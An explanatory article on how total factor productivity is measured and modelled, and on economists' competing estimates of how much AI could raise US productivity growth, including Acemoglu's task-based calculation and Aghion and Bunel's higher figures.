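# Could AI Speed Up Innovation Enough to Multiply Total Factor Productivity Growth?

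## What total factor productivity is and why new ideas raise it

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It rises when an economy produces more with the same workers, hours, machines and buildings, either because somebody has invented a better process or because firms organise existing ones better. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they measure its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital growth from the growth of output. In the United States, TFP has lately grown by about 1% a year.

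Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led some economists to ask whether that rate could rise to several times its usual level. The argument is that new ideas raise TFP, human researchers produced nearly all of them until recently, and machines that did the same work might produce many more. Forecasts range from a few tenths of a percentage point of extra growth a year to growth that keeps accelerating. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about two equations, one that divides output growth among its sources and one that links new technology to research effort.

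### Growth accounting

Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, traces the standard way of measuring TFP to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. Solow started from a production function, an equation that gives output Y in terms of capital K and labour L, with a multiplier A for how effectively the economy uses them: Y = A × F(K, L). A 1% rise in capital raises output by some fraction of 1%, and nobody can observe that fraction. Solow's way round this was to assume that each input earns what it adds to output at the margin. The fraction then equals capital's share of total income, which the national accounts do record, and the same goes for labour. The result is the growth-accounting equation:

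output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

Statisticians have figures for every term except TFP growth, so they solve for it. Economists call the answer the Solow residual.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6% in 2025, while capital input grew 2.7% and labour input 1.1%. With a labour share of 0.6 and a capital share of 0.4, capital contributed 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08 percentage points and labour 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66. Subtracting their total of 1.74 from 2.6 leaves 0.86 points for total factor productivity growth. The bureau, using unrounded data, published 0.8%. So about two thirds of the year's growth came from using more inputs and a third from using them better.

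In news reports, "productivity" usually means labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It rose 2.2% in 2025, well over twice as fast as TFP. Labour productivity also rises when each worker has more capital to work with (capital deepening) and when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced. The bureau attributes 0.9 percentage points of the growth to capital per hour, 0.4 to changes in the workforce's education and experience, and 0.8 to TFP, which add up to 2.1 rather than 2.2 because of rounding.

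Labour productivity usually grows faster than TFP, but in 2021 it grew more slowly. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, TFP grew 3.9% that year and labour productivity only 2.0%. Businesses were rehiring after the pandemic. Hours worked rose 5.5% while capital input grew only 2.2%, so capital per hour worked fell by about 3.3%. The people returning to work were also younger and less educated than average, which lowered the bureau's index of workforce quality by 0.8%. With the same shares as before, 3.9 − (0.4 × 3.3) − (0.6 × 0.8) comes to 2.1, close to the published 2.0% for labour productivity.

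The distinction matters for AI because a boom in data-centre construction can raise labour productivity through capital deepening alone. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, warns that a temporary surge of investment without underlying innovation is a misleading sign of where an economy is heading.

### From TFP growth to GDP growth

Many forecasts about AI are forecasts of GDP, which can grow faster than TFP because a rise in TFP also leads to more capital. If TFP rises by 1%, output rises by 1% with no change in inputs. If people keep investing the same share of their income, investment also rises by 1%, and in time so does the capital stock. With a capital share of 0.4, that adds another 0.4% to output. Investing the same share of that extra output adds 0.16%, then 0.064%, and so on. In total, output rises by 1% ÷ (1 − 0.4), or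 about 1.67%.

The algebra is shorter. In steady growth, capital grows at the same rate as output. Putting that into the growth-accounting equation and rearranging gives:

growth of output per worker = TFP growth ÷ labour share

Aghion, Jones and Jones reach the same formula in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, writing the labour share as one minus the capital share. With a labour share of 0.6, steady TFP growth of 1% a year therefore raises output per worker by about 1.7% a year. Growth accounting would attribute the extra 0.7 points to capital deepening, although they would not have happened without the TFP growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) describe investment in equipment and skills as largely a result of TFP growth in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, partly because productivity gains in manufacturing make equipment cheaper to buy.

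Subtracting workforce growth from a GDP growth forecast and multiplying the result by 0.6 gives a forecast of TFP growth. For example, a forecast of 10% GDP growth, with a workforce growing 0.5% a year, implies TFP growth of about 5.7%. By the same conversion, tripling TFP growth from 1% to 3% would raise growth in output per worker from 1.7% to 5%.

The formula fits the record from 1987 to 2025. The bureau's TFP measure grew 0.9% a year, which divided by 0.6 gives 1.5%. Adding 0.5% a year for a better-qualified workforce gives 2.0%, exactly the recorded growth of labour productivity. The match is partly luck, because two departures from the formula roughly cancel: the labour share implied by the bureau's averages is nearer 0.65, and its measure of capital input grew faster than output, at 3.4% a year against 2.9%.

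The conversion holds when growth is steady and labour's share of income is stable, and AI could disturb both conditions. Building capital takes years, so a sudden jump in TFP would at first raise output roughly one for one. If machines took over enough tasks to lift capital's share of income from 0.4 to 0.6, the multiplier would rise from 1.67 to 2.5.

Some economists let technology multiply only labour in the production function, rather than both capital and labour, and still call the result TFP. Growth figures in these "labour-augmenting" units have already been divided by the labour share. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports American TFP growth of around 1.3% a year since the 1950s on that basis. With a labour share of 0.6, that is about 0.8% in the units used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

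### What else the residual contains

TFP is what remains after subtraction, so it includes every influence on output that the input figures miss. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. Hulten divides this ignorance into parts that economists want, such as technical and organisational innovation, and parts they don't, such as measurement error and badly specified models. He also insists that TFP growth differs from technical change, which people tend to forget when they treat the residual as a measure of invention.

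One component is misallocation, which occurs when labour and capital are in firms or jobs where they produce less than they could elsewhere. Jones points to Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades. Neither country can have lost its stock of ideas, so the likely explanation is that resources moved to less productive uses. Allocation in the United States may have improved. Jones cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, who found that declining discrimination against women and Black Americans added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. He tentatively attributes the same 0.3 points of his 1.3% TFP figure to better allocation, but admits a lot of uncertainty. Other work has found that allocation in American manufacturing got worse. Gains from better allocation must eventually run out, since an economy can do no better than put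 every resource to its best use. They are therefore a level effect, a one-time rise in productivity, even if the rise takes fifty years.

The residual also changes with how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Çakır Melek and Gallin, in *The Future of U.S. Productivity*, describe how firms keep staff in a recession even though there is less for them to do, and run their equipment more intensively in a boom. The statistics capture these changes poorly. A half-idle machine still counts as a whole machine, for example, so measured productivity falls in recessions and rises in booms. This is one reason annual TFP figures are so erratic. American TFP grew 3.9% in 2021 and fell 1.1% in 2022, a swing that changes in technology can't plausibly explain. A year or two of high TFP growth is therefore weak evidence of a lasting increase.

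Unrecorded investment also distorts the residual. Sytsma compares a company that spends $100 million on a factory with one that spends $100 million developing its own AI model, redesigning its processes around it and retraining its staff. The factory counts as investment, but much of the AI spending counts as an ordinary operating cost, so the second company appears to use up labour and materials while producing little. Measured TFP is too low while firms build such assets, and it can be too high later, when the assets yield output that no recorded input explains.

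Statisticians do count formal research and development. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats R&D as a form of capital, alongside software and machinery, so a company's own return on its research is counted as a contribution from capital, and only the benefits that spill over to others are left for TFP. Hulten points out that if research were worth no more to society than to the firm that paid for it, careful accounting would assign its whole effect to inputs and the innovation part of the residual would vanish. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the contribution of R&D to TFP growth at 0.2 points a year between 1987 and 2024, out of a total of 0.9. This share can be small even if ideas drive TFP, because many ideas come from abroad or from activities that a company wouldn't book as R&D.

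Errors in measuring output also distort TFP. To get real output, statisticians must strip out inflation, which requires knowing how much of a new smartphone's higher price reflects a better phone. If they underrate the improvement, they overstate inflation and understate TFP. The output of hospitals, law firms and free online services is even harder to measure. Statisticians also keep revising the data they do have. In December 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised 2024 TFP growth for private business by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.5%, and by March 2026 the published figure was 1.6%. A 0.2-point revision is about a fifth of a normal year's growth.

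Most of these disturbances average out over a decade or two, or reach a limit. Theories of long-run growth concentrate on ideas because their effects last and have no such limit.

### Why ideas can sustain growth and capital cannot

An economy that only accumulated capital would eventually stop growing. With a capital share of 0.4, doubling the capital per worker multiplies output per worker by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. If investment is a fixed fraction of income, it also rises by 32%, but twice as many machines wear out each year. As the capital stock grows, replacement takes a growing share of investment, until it takes all of it and the stock stops growing. Solow proved the general version of this in the 1950s. He could explain continuing growth only by assuming that technology improved for reasons outside his model.

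Paul Romer included the causes of technological progress in a model of economic growth, work that later won him a Nobel prize. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treats technology as a set of instructions for combining raw materials. Instructions differ from ordinary goods because they are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's. Every workshop needs its own lathe, but all of them can use the same design for one, and after someone has paid to produce the design, each further use of it costs nothing.

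Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte computer disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers, who make 100,000 drives a year. To double production, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Suppose the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory could make. With two factories and 200 workers, it would have doubled every input, including engineering time, and would produce three times as much storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Doubling the physical inputs is enough to double output, so improving the ideas as well must more than double it.

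Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, contrasts ideas with capital by noting that one more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on capital *per person* but on the *total* stock of ideas. An economy with a growing workforce has to keep buying computers just to stop capital per worker from falling, but every new worker can use the same spreadsheet code.

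Romer distinguishes ideas from skills. The ability to add is useful knowledge, but it is tied to a human body. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, training a second person costs as much as training the first, and the skill is lost when the person dies.

### The idea production function

If ideas drive TFP, the next thing to know is what determines how fast they arrive. The usual answer is an equation called the idea production function:

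dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the amount by which it improves per unit of time. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, adjusted for how productive they are. (A constant in front of the right-hand side would only change the units.)

The exponent λ determines how much more progress researchers make when more of them work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.41 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

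The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

When β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate for ever, as Romer assumed in his 1990 model. When β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve, and when β is 3, each doubling cuts it to an eighth. If β is between zero and 1, past discoveries can still help researchers, in the sense that the absolute amount of progress per researcher rises, though more slowly than technology itself. If β is above 1, that amount shrinks. Jones reports estimates of β from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, with about 3 for the American economy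 as a whole.

The steady growth rate follows in two steps. Taking logarithms, log(growth rate) = λ log R − β log A. In steady growth the left-hand side does not change over time, so the changes on the right must cancel: λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of A. Hence, with A standing for TFP:

TFP growth = λ × growth of research effort ÷ β

If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort growing 3% a year supports TFP growth of 1% a year. Jones uses the same ratio of one third in a rough accounting of American growth since the 1950s, though he measures productivity in labour-augmenting units. He attributes 1 percentage point of the 3% growth in research effort to a growing labour force and 2 points to a rising share of workers doing research.

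In this formula, TFP growth depends on how fast research grows, not on how much research there is. Suppose AI tools made every researcher twice as productive overnight and then never improved again. With λ at 1, TFP growth would jump from 1% to 2%. But technology would then advance faster, so the remaining ideas would get harder to find more quickly, and growth would slide back towards 1%. By Jones's calculations, it would be halfway back after 14 years if β is 3. This is another level effect, because TFP would end up about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been but would grow no faster. If β is 0.2, growth would take about 200 years to get halfway back, slow enough that people living through the first century could reasonably call the change permanent. TFP would eventually be 32 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

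A lasting rise in the growth rate, called a growth effect, is harder to achieve. To keep TFP growing at 3% a year with β at 3, effective research effort has to grow 9% a year indefinitely, doubling about every eight years. Humans cannot sustain this, because the share of people working as researchers cannot exceed 100% and years of schooling are limited by lifespan. Once those stop rising, only population growth can increase research effort in Jones's account.

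A machine that does research could therefore matter more than one that does other work. A machine that drives a lorry adds one driver's worth of transport, whereas one that does research adds to R, and its discoveries can raise output in every firm able to use them. The limits that Romer described for skill in people also don't apply to research skill in software. Developers can copy a program, so the number of machine researchers can grow as fast as the supply of chips to run them, even if the population doesn't grow. The discoveries can also increase R. In one case that Aghion and colleagues consider, machines do every research task, so research effort consists of capital. Better ideas raise output, higher output funds more capital, and the capital produces more ideas. With β below 1, as in their example, growth then accelerates without limit. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in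 *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a loop between fields, in which progress in one research sector speeds up research in others. They find that growth explodes only if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Two points count against treating research as too special. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, if some research tasks still need people and nothing can replace them, the scarcity of human labour holds back the whole process. And Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, expect dramatic effects from fully automating production alone, since machines could then build more machines.

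## What would count as a jump in productivity growth

How dramatic any of these effects would be depends on what productivity growth has done before, and in the United States its long-run average has moved within a narrow range. TFP grew by about 1.9% a year between 1950 and 1973. It then slowed abruptly, to about 0.7% a year from 1974 to 1981, and got back only to about 1% in the 1980s and 1990s. For the years since 1990, the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these averages for private nonfarm business in its March 2026 release:

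| Period | TFP growth per year | Labour productivity growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–07 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–19 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–25 | 1.0% | 2.2% |

The bureau's periods follow the business cycle, which helps average out recessions but splits the information-technology boom that ran from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. The boom looks small in these figures, with TFP growth rising by 0.4 percentage points after 2000 and falling by 0.7 points after 2007.

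The boom looks bigger in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, by Li (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The paper uses the boom's own dates, and its TFP series removes the effect of changes in how hard firms work their staff and equipment. TFP grew 2% a year from 1996 to 2004, 0.5% from 2005 to 2022, and 0.7% from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026. By this measure, annual growth fell by 1.5 percentage points when the boom ended.

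The boom added about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth for about nine years. Nine years of growth at 2% instead of 0.5% leaves TFP 14% higher. With 0.5 points of extra growth a year, the gain is about 5%.

Li's figures also show why a multiple is a poor definition of a jump. Growth of 2% is four times growth of 0.5%, so a return to the pace of the late 1990s would count as a severalfold increase on 2005–22, even though the economy has grown that fast within living memory. The highest sustained rates on record are a better yardstick. American TFP growth has twice averaged about 2% a year for most of a decade or longer, in 1950–73 and in 1996–2004. A decade at 2% would therefore match the best periods since the war, whereas a decade at 3% would be unprecedented in the United States.

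The rise in productivity growth since 2019 is well within its historical range. Carollo, Crane and colleagues think its likely causes predate the spread of generative AI (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

### England's longer acceleration

The other precedent is the Industrial Revolution. No one collected output statistics in medieval England, so *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) infers productivity from wages and population, which historians can trace back to 1250. Land was fixed, so more workers meant less land each and lower wages. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. This suggests that productivity had grown little or not at all, because growth would have raised wages for the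 same number of people. From the seventeenth century onwards, wages were higher for a given population, and the size of the difference gives the estimate of productivity growth.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that TFP growth in England was zero before 1600, 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The last two rates are roughly 0.2% and 0.5% a year. US TFP now grows about 1% a year, twice England's rate from 1810 to 1860.

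England's acceleration around 1810 was smaller in percentage points than the American boom of the 1990s. It mattered more because England did not fall back to its old rate after nine years, as the United States did. England's productivity growth also took more than two centuries to rise from zero to half a per cent.

These estimates are less certain than modern ones. For the period after 1810, there is a 95% probability that growth was between 3% and 8% per decade. An earlier series by the economist Gregory Clark implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas the newer estimates show it nearly doubling between 1500 and 1850.

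The treatment of land matters even more. Before steam, producing energy took land, and coal removed much of that constraint. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore let the importance of land fall after 1760. Their estimate of how much 1% more land raises output drops from 0.54% to 0.29% by 1860. When they hold it constant instead, TFP growth jumps fivefold, from 3% per decade in the two centuries before 1800 to 16% per decade, or about 1.5% a year, afterwards. Their preferred figures imply a rise of two and a half times, with the declining importance of land explaining the rest of the faster growth in output. They point out that whether to call this change productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed a model one uses. Economists would face the same choice if AI made human labour less of a bottleneck.

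### What different growth rates add up to

The difference between 1% and 3% TFP growth becomes large only over time. The table shows the total rise in TFP at four steady growth rates. The last column uses the earlier conversion, with a labour share of 0.6, to give output per worker once investment has kept pace.

| TFP growth per year | TFP after 10 years | TFP after 25 years | Output per worker after 25 years |
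| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | +10% | +28% | +51% |
| 2% | +22% | +64% | +127% |
| 3% | +34% | +109% | +239% |
| 5% | +63% | +239% | +640% |

Tripling annual TFP growth from 1% to 3% leaves TFP 22% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be, and 63% higher after twenty-five. TFP doubles in about 70 years at 1% growth, 23 years at 3%, and 14 years at 5%.

A decade of faster TFP growth can come from a one-time gain in the level of TFP (a level effect) or a lasting rise in its growth rate (a growth effect). Suppose TFP normally grows 1% a year, and AI eventually lets every firm produce 10% more from the same inputs. If firms take ten years to adopt it, TFP would grow about 2% a year during that decade, then return to 1%. If AI instead raised growth to 2% permanently, the first ten years would look the same, with TFP about 22% higher by the end of them. By year 25, TFP would be 41% above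 its starting level with the one-time gain and 64% above it with the lasting change. A one-time gain of 22%, spread over ten years, would be enough to hold growth at 3% for the decade.

The 1990s boom may well have been a level effect of this kind. Growth rose for nine years as firms adopted computers and the internet, then returned to a low rate, though the productivity gains remained. Statistical models still classify those years as a separate high-growth period because they identify long stretches with a different average growth rate, regardless of cause. In the sections that follow, a "high-growth regime" therefore need not be permanent.

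### How a regime-switching model works

Quarterly productivity figures are so erratic that a change in the trend is hard to see by eye. Kahn and Rich found in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006) that annualised labour productivity growth had been above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters since 1947. They used a regime-switching model to separate the trend from the noise.

The model assumes that trend growth switches occasionally between two rates, one high and one low. Kahn and Rich estimated the rates and the dates of the switches by finding the values that best fitted the data. For labour productivity, the rates were 2.9% and 1.3% a year. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) updates the same model and gets 3.0% and 1.3%. Subtracting half a percentage point for a better-qualified workforce and multiplying by a labour share of 0.6 converts these rates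 to steady TFP growth of about 1.5% and 0.5%.

The calculation then goes through the data one quarter at a time. It starts with the previous quarter's probability that the economy was in the high-growth regime and adjusts it for the small chance of a switch since then. Next it compares how likely the new figures would be under each regime. The more likely they are under one regime than the other, the more the probability shifts towards that regime.

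A simplified version that uses only labour productivity and ignores the chance of a switch shows how little one quarter's data can change the probability of high growth. Suppose that probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and productivity then grows at an annualised 4% for a quarter. The quarterly figures have a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, so a reading of 4% is only about 1.2 times as likely when the trend is 3.0% as when it is 1.3%. The odds become 1.2 to 4, and the probability rises to 23%. Growth would have to average 3% for about ten years to raise the probability from 20% to 90%.

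Ten years is too long to be much use to a central bank, so Kahn and Rich added two more series: real pay per hour, and consumer spending relative to hours worked. Growth theory implies that both follow the same long-run trend as productivity, and in the postwar data they do. Each has its own short-term noise, so the three together show the trend more clearly than any one alone. A fourth series, total hours worked, helps remove business-cycle swings.

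A second model, by the economists Andrew Foerster and Christian Matthes, follows the same logic. The San Francisco Fed applies it separately to labour productivity and TFP, so readers can compare the two.

For any date, either model can produce a real-time estimate, which uses only the data available then, or a retrospective one, which also uses data published since. The probability for 1996 looks much more decisive in a retrospective estimate because it includes data from the boom that followed.

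### How soon economists have noticed past shifts

The 1973 productivity slowdown went unrecognised for years. Kahn and Rich report a widespread view that policymakers therefore overestimated how fast the economy could grow and set interest rates too low, which contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed. In the late 1990s, many economists made the opposite mistake and refused to believe that productivity growth had accelerated. As late as 2000, Robert Gordon, a prominent sceptic, attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle.

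To see whether their model would have done better, Kahn and Rich ran it on the data available each August. The 1997 data barely changed the long-run forecast. By 1998 the estimated probability of high growth had clearly risen, and by 1999 it was almost the same as the estimate made with full hindsight. The model would therefore have needed about two years to detect the jump. The test somewhat favors the model, though, because Kahn and Rich built it after the boom and knew what it had to detect.

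Kahn and Rich's model was already facing a harder test when they published. From mid-2005 it indicated a possible return to low growth, mainly because pay was rising slowly. The government then revised the pay figures upwards, the signal disappeared, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the underlying trend was still strong. The Cleveland Fed now dates the start of the slow period to 2005, so the original signal was right even though better data had removed it. By 2007 the model again indicated low growth, and its reading was close to the retrospective one.

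Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that revisions like that one, often made several years after the statistics are first released, explain some of the change over time in estimates of the American productivity trend. Most of the change comes from new data on productivity growth in later years, so economists would have to wait for those data even if the first statistics were more accurate.

Central bankers acknowledge that shifts in productivity growth are hard to identify as they happen. *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (Williams, 2026) discusses how to understand structural change while it is under way. Williams, president of the New York Fed, called real-time identification "extraordinarily difficult", as quoted in *Fed's Williams: Productivity shifts hard to spot in real time* (Reuters, 2026). One reason he gave is that people adjust their expectations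 only gradually, so a permanent rise in productivity growth at first affects the economy much as a temporary one would.

### Current readings

The Kahn–Rich model put the probability of a high-growth regime below 5% until the autumn of 2024, but the Cleveland Fed reported in January 2025 that it had jumped to 41%. Much of the increase came from the government's revision of the national accounts back to 2018, which raised estimated labour productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year. The revision also added 0.28 points to growth in consumption relative to hours and 0.35 points to growth in hourly pay. The Cleveland Fed's researchers suspect that these two changes affected the model's result more than the change in productivity growth did.

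The probability has since fallen. St. Louis Fed staff used the same approach and got 25% for the first quarter of 2026 (*How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, 2026).

In the Foerster–Matthes model, the probability of a high-growth regime at the end of 2025 was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026). The TFP-based estimate is more relevant to whether innovation has sped up. Capital deepening during an investment boom would produce a gap like the one between the two estimates. Li calculates that extra capital and more intensive use of workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5% annual growth in labour productivity since 2023, nearly double their contribution between 2005 and 2022.

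The San Francisco letter nevertheless finds grounds for "cautious optimism" in the 1990s. It reruns the model on data ending in 1997, when the boom was already under way. Both probabilities were rising by then, with the one based on labour productivity ahead, but neither made it certain that a period of high growth had begun. Today's pattern looks similar. Uncertainty in 1997 was even greater than the rerun suggests, because the rerun uses today's revised figures rather than the preliminary ones economists had then.

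The rerun is good evidence that a weak TFP reading does not rule out a boom in progress. It is weaker evidence for a boom, because the comparison was chosen with the knowledge that a boom had followed. Other increases in the probability were not followed by such a clear boom. The Cleveland Fed describes the mid-1980s and early 1990s as ambiguous and counts several false alarms, mostly around turning points such as the 2007–09 recession.

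Data since the letter have not settled the matter. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly TFP series, TFP rose 1.1% over the four quarters to the middle of 2026, but fell 0.4% after adjustment for how hard firms worked their staff and equipment. Labour productivity grew at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter, leaving it 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). In the same release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, a revision equal to nearly half the gap between the model's two regimes.

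### Growth faster than either regime

All these probabilities refer to a return to the faster of two growth rates that the United States has already experienced. Even a probability of 100% would mean labour productivity growth of about 3% a year and TFP growth of perhaps 1.5%. The models cannot represent TFP growth at several times the current rate.

If TFP growth rose to 3% and labour productivity growth eventually reached 5%, the probability of the high-growth regime in the simplified calculation above would go from 20% to 90% in about three years instead of ten. It would then stay near 100%, and the model would treat the extra two points of growth as a long run of positive random shocks. Economists could add a third, faster regime, but they would have to assume its growth rate because the postwar data contain no example of one. A model fitted to data from England before 1600 would have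 had the same problem, because the only growth rate in those data was zero.

A change that large would be easier to see without a model. If noise is independent from quarter to quarter, averaging over twenty quarters reduces its standard deviation from about 4 percentage points to about 0.9. An average of 5% over five years would then be more than two standard errors above the 3% of the best postwar periods. But five years would not be enough to tell a lasting change in the growth rate from a large one-time gain that was still spreading among firms.

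## The case for a modest lift within the historical range

Many economists who study AI expect it to raise annual productivity growth by a few tenths of a percentage point, or by about one point at most. TFP has recently grown 1% a year, so a gain of that size would leave growth no higher than the 2% or so of the best postwar periods. These economists argue that AI makes some tasks cheaper, but that those tasks account for a limited share of spending in the economy. They also expect firms to use AI only where it is profitable, and to take years to reorganise around it, as they did with electricity and computers.

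People who hold this view don't regard the gain as trivial. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the lowest of the well-known estimates and said of it, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years" (quoted in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*).

### The task-based formula

Acemoglu set out his calculation in a 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He treats the economy as a large collection of tasks, such as answering a customer's question or checking an invoice, and multiplies two quantities:

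TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Suppose an economy spends $100 on all its tasks, and AI cuts the cost of $5 worth of them by 15%. The same output now costs $99.25. The economy can use the 75 cents it has saved to produce more, so TFP is about 0.75% higher.

A theorem that Hulten proved in 1978 justifies counting only the direct savings when changes are small, even though cheaper tasks also change prices and lead workers and capital to move elsewhere. In an efficient economy, labour and capital already earn about the same at the margin wherever they work, so moving a little of either makes almost no difference to total output.

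The formula is an approximation for large changes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work through a case where it gives a TFP gain of 3.2% but the exact gain is 2.9%. The formula overstates the gain because tasks in their model are poor substitutes for one another. The tasks that AI makes cheaper therefore shrink as a share of spending, and further savings on them matter less.

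Acemoglu builds each of the two quantities from two numbers. Tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up account for about 20% of GDP, and he assumes that firms will find AI profitable for 23% of these within ten years. That makes 4.6% of the economy's tasks. On the cost side, he takes an average saving of 27% on labour and multiplies it by 0.57, labour's share of the cost of the affected tasks, since the rest of the cost doesn't change. That makes about 15%. Altogether:

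0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

The gain is 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which would raise TFP growth of 1% to 1.07%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figure for 2024 growth by about three times that annual gain.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the 27% comes from experiments on tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expects smaller savings on other tasks, which depend heavily on context. Allowing for these smaller savings brought his 2024 estimate below 0.53%.

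### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own numbers into the same formula and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The last column of this table shows Acemoglu's ten-year total if only one of his inputs changes to theirs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's total with only this input changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
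| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | |

The first input makes the most difference. Acemoglu's 20% comes from research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who looked for tasks that a language model, or software built on one, could help people finish in half the time. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study that uses the abilities each job requires to estimate that AI could affect about 60% of American work. That figure is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but they assume the two are similar. A bigger worry is that such a broad measure probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only slightly. Yet Aghion and Bunel assume the whole 60% would see the savings that researchers measured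 in customer service, professional writing and programming, where language models do unusually well.

They have the stronger argument on profitability. The 23% comes from a computer vision study that estimated the share of visual tasks American firms could profitably automate at current costs. Using that figure for a whole decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, and at that pace the study's projections reach roughly 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80%. But a task that becomes profitable to automate in year nine may still be done by hand in year ten, so 50% is closer to an upper limit on use than a forecast.

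The disagreement about savings is smaller. Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, which found gains of 14% for customer service staff and 40% for professional writing. Aghion and Bunel use 25% for customer service because the gain grew to about that level after a few months. They also add an experiment with programmers that found a 56% gain, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow.

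Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by taking the lowest and then the highest plausible value of every input. They also make a separate estimate by assuming that AI will do as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom. At a labour share of 0.6, their 0.68 points of TFP growth would in time add 1.1 points to labour productivity growth, which falls between the two. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the second method assumes that AI will resemble earlier technologies, so it can't test whether it will.

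Most later estimates made with the formula fall between those in these two papers. Cunningham's compilation includes estimates from OECD economists of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for American TFP, and one of about 0.3 for the euro area from work for the European Central Bank. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on the web and cloud computing, and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

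### Newer inputs

Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports it as a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade. A month later, Acemoglu defended it in an essay for the first issue of The Humanist Review, which Rediff's *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'* identifies as a Microsoft AI magazine.

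In the essay, AI still takes over about 5% of work, but the reasoning has changed. According to Inc. Russia's summary, AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20% of American work, by the end of the 2020s, but firms will automate only a quarter of that within ten years, judging by how electricity and computers spread. The 5% figure now rests on how quickly firms will adopt AI rather than on where AI would be profitable. This is a sturdier basis, because falling computing costs undermine estimates of profitability much more than estimates of adoption speed. Acemoglu concedes that models have improved faster than he expected, but he sees few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things.

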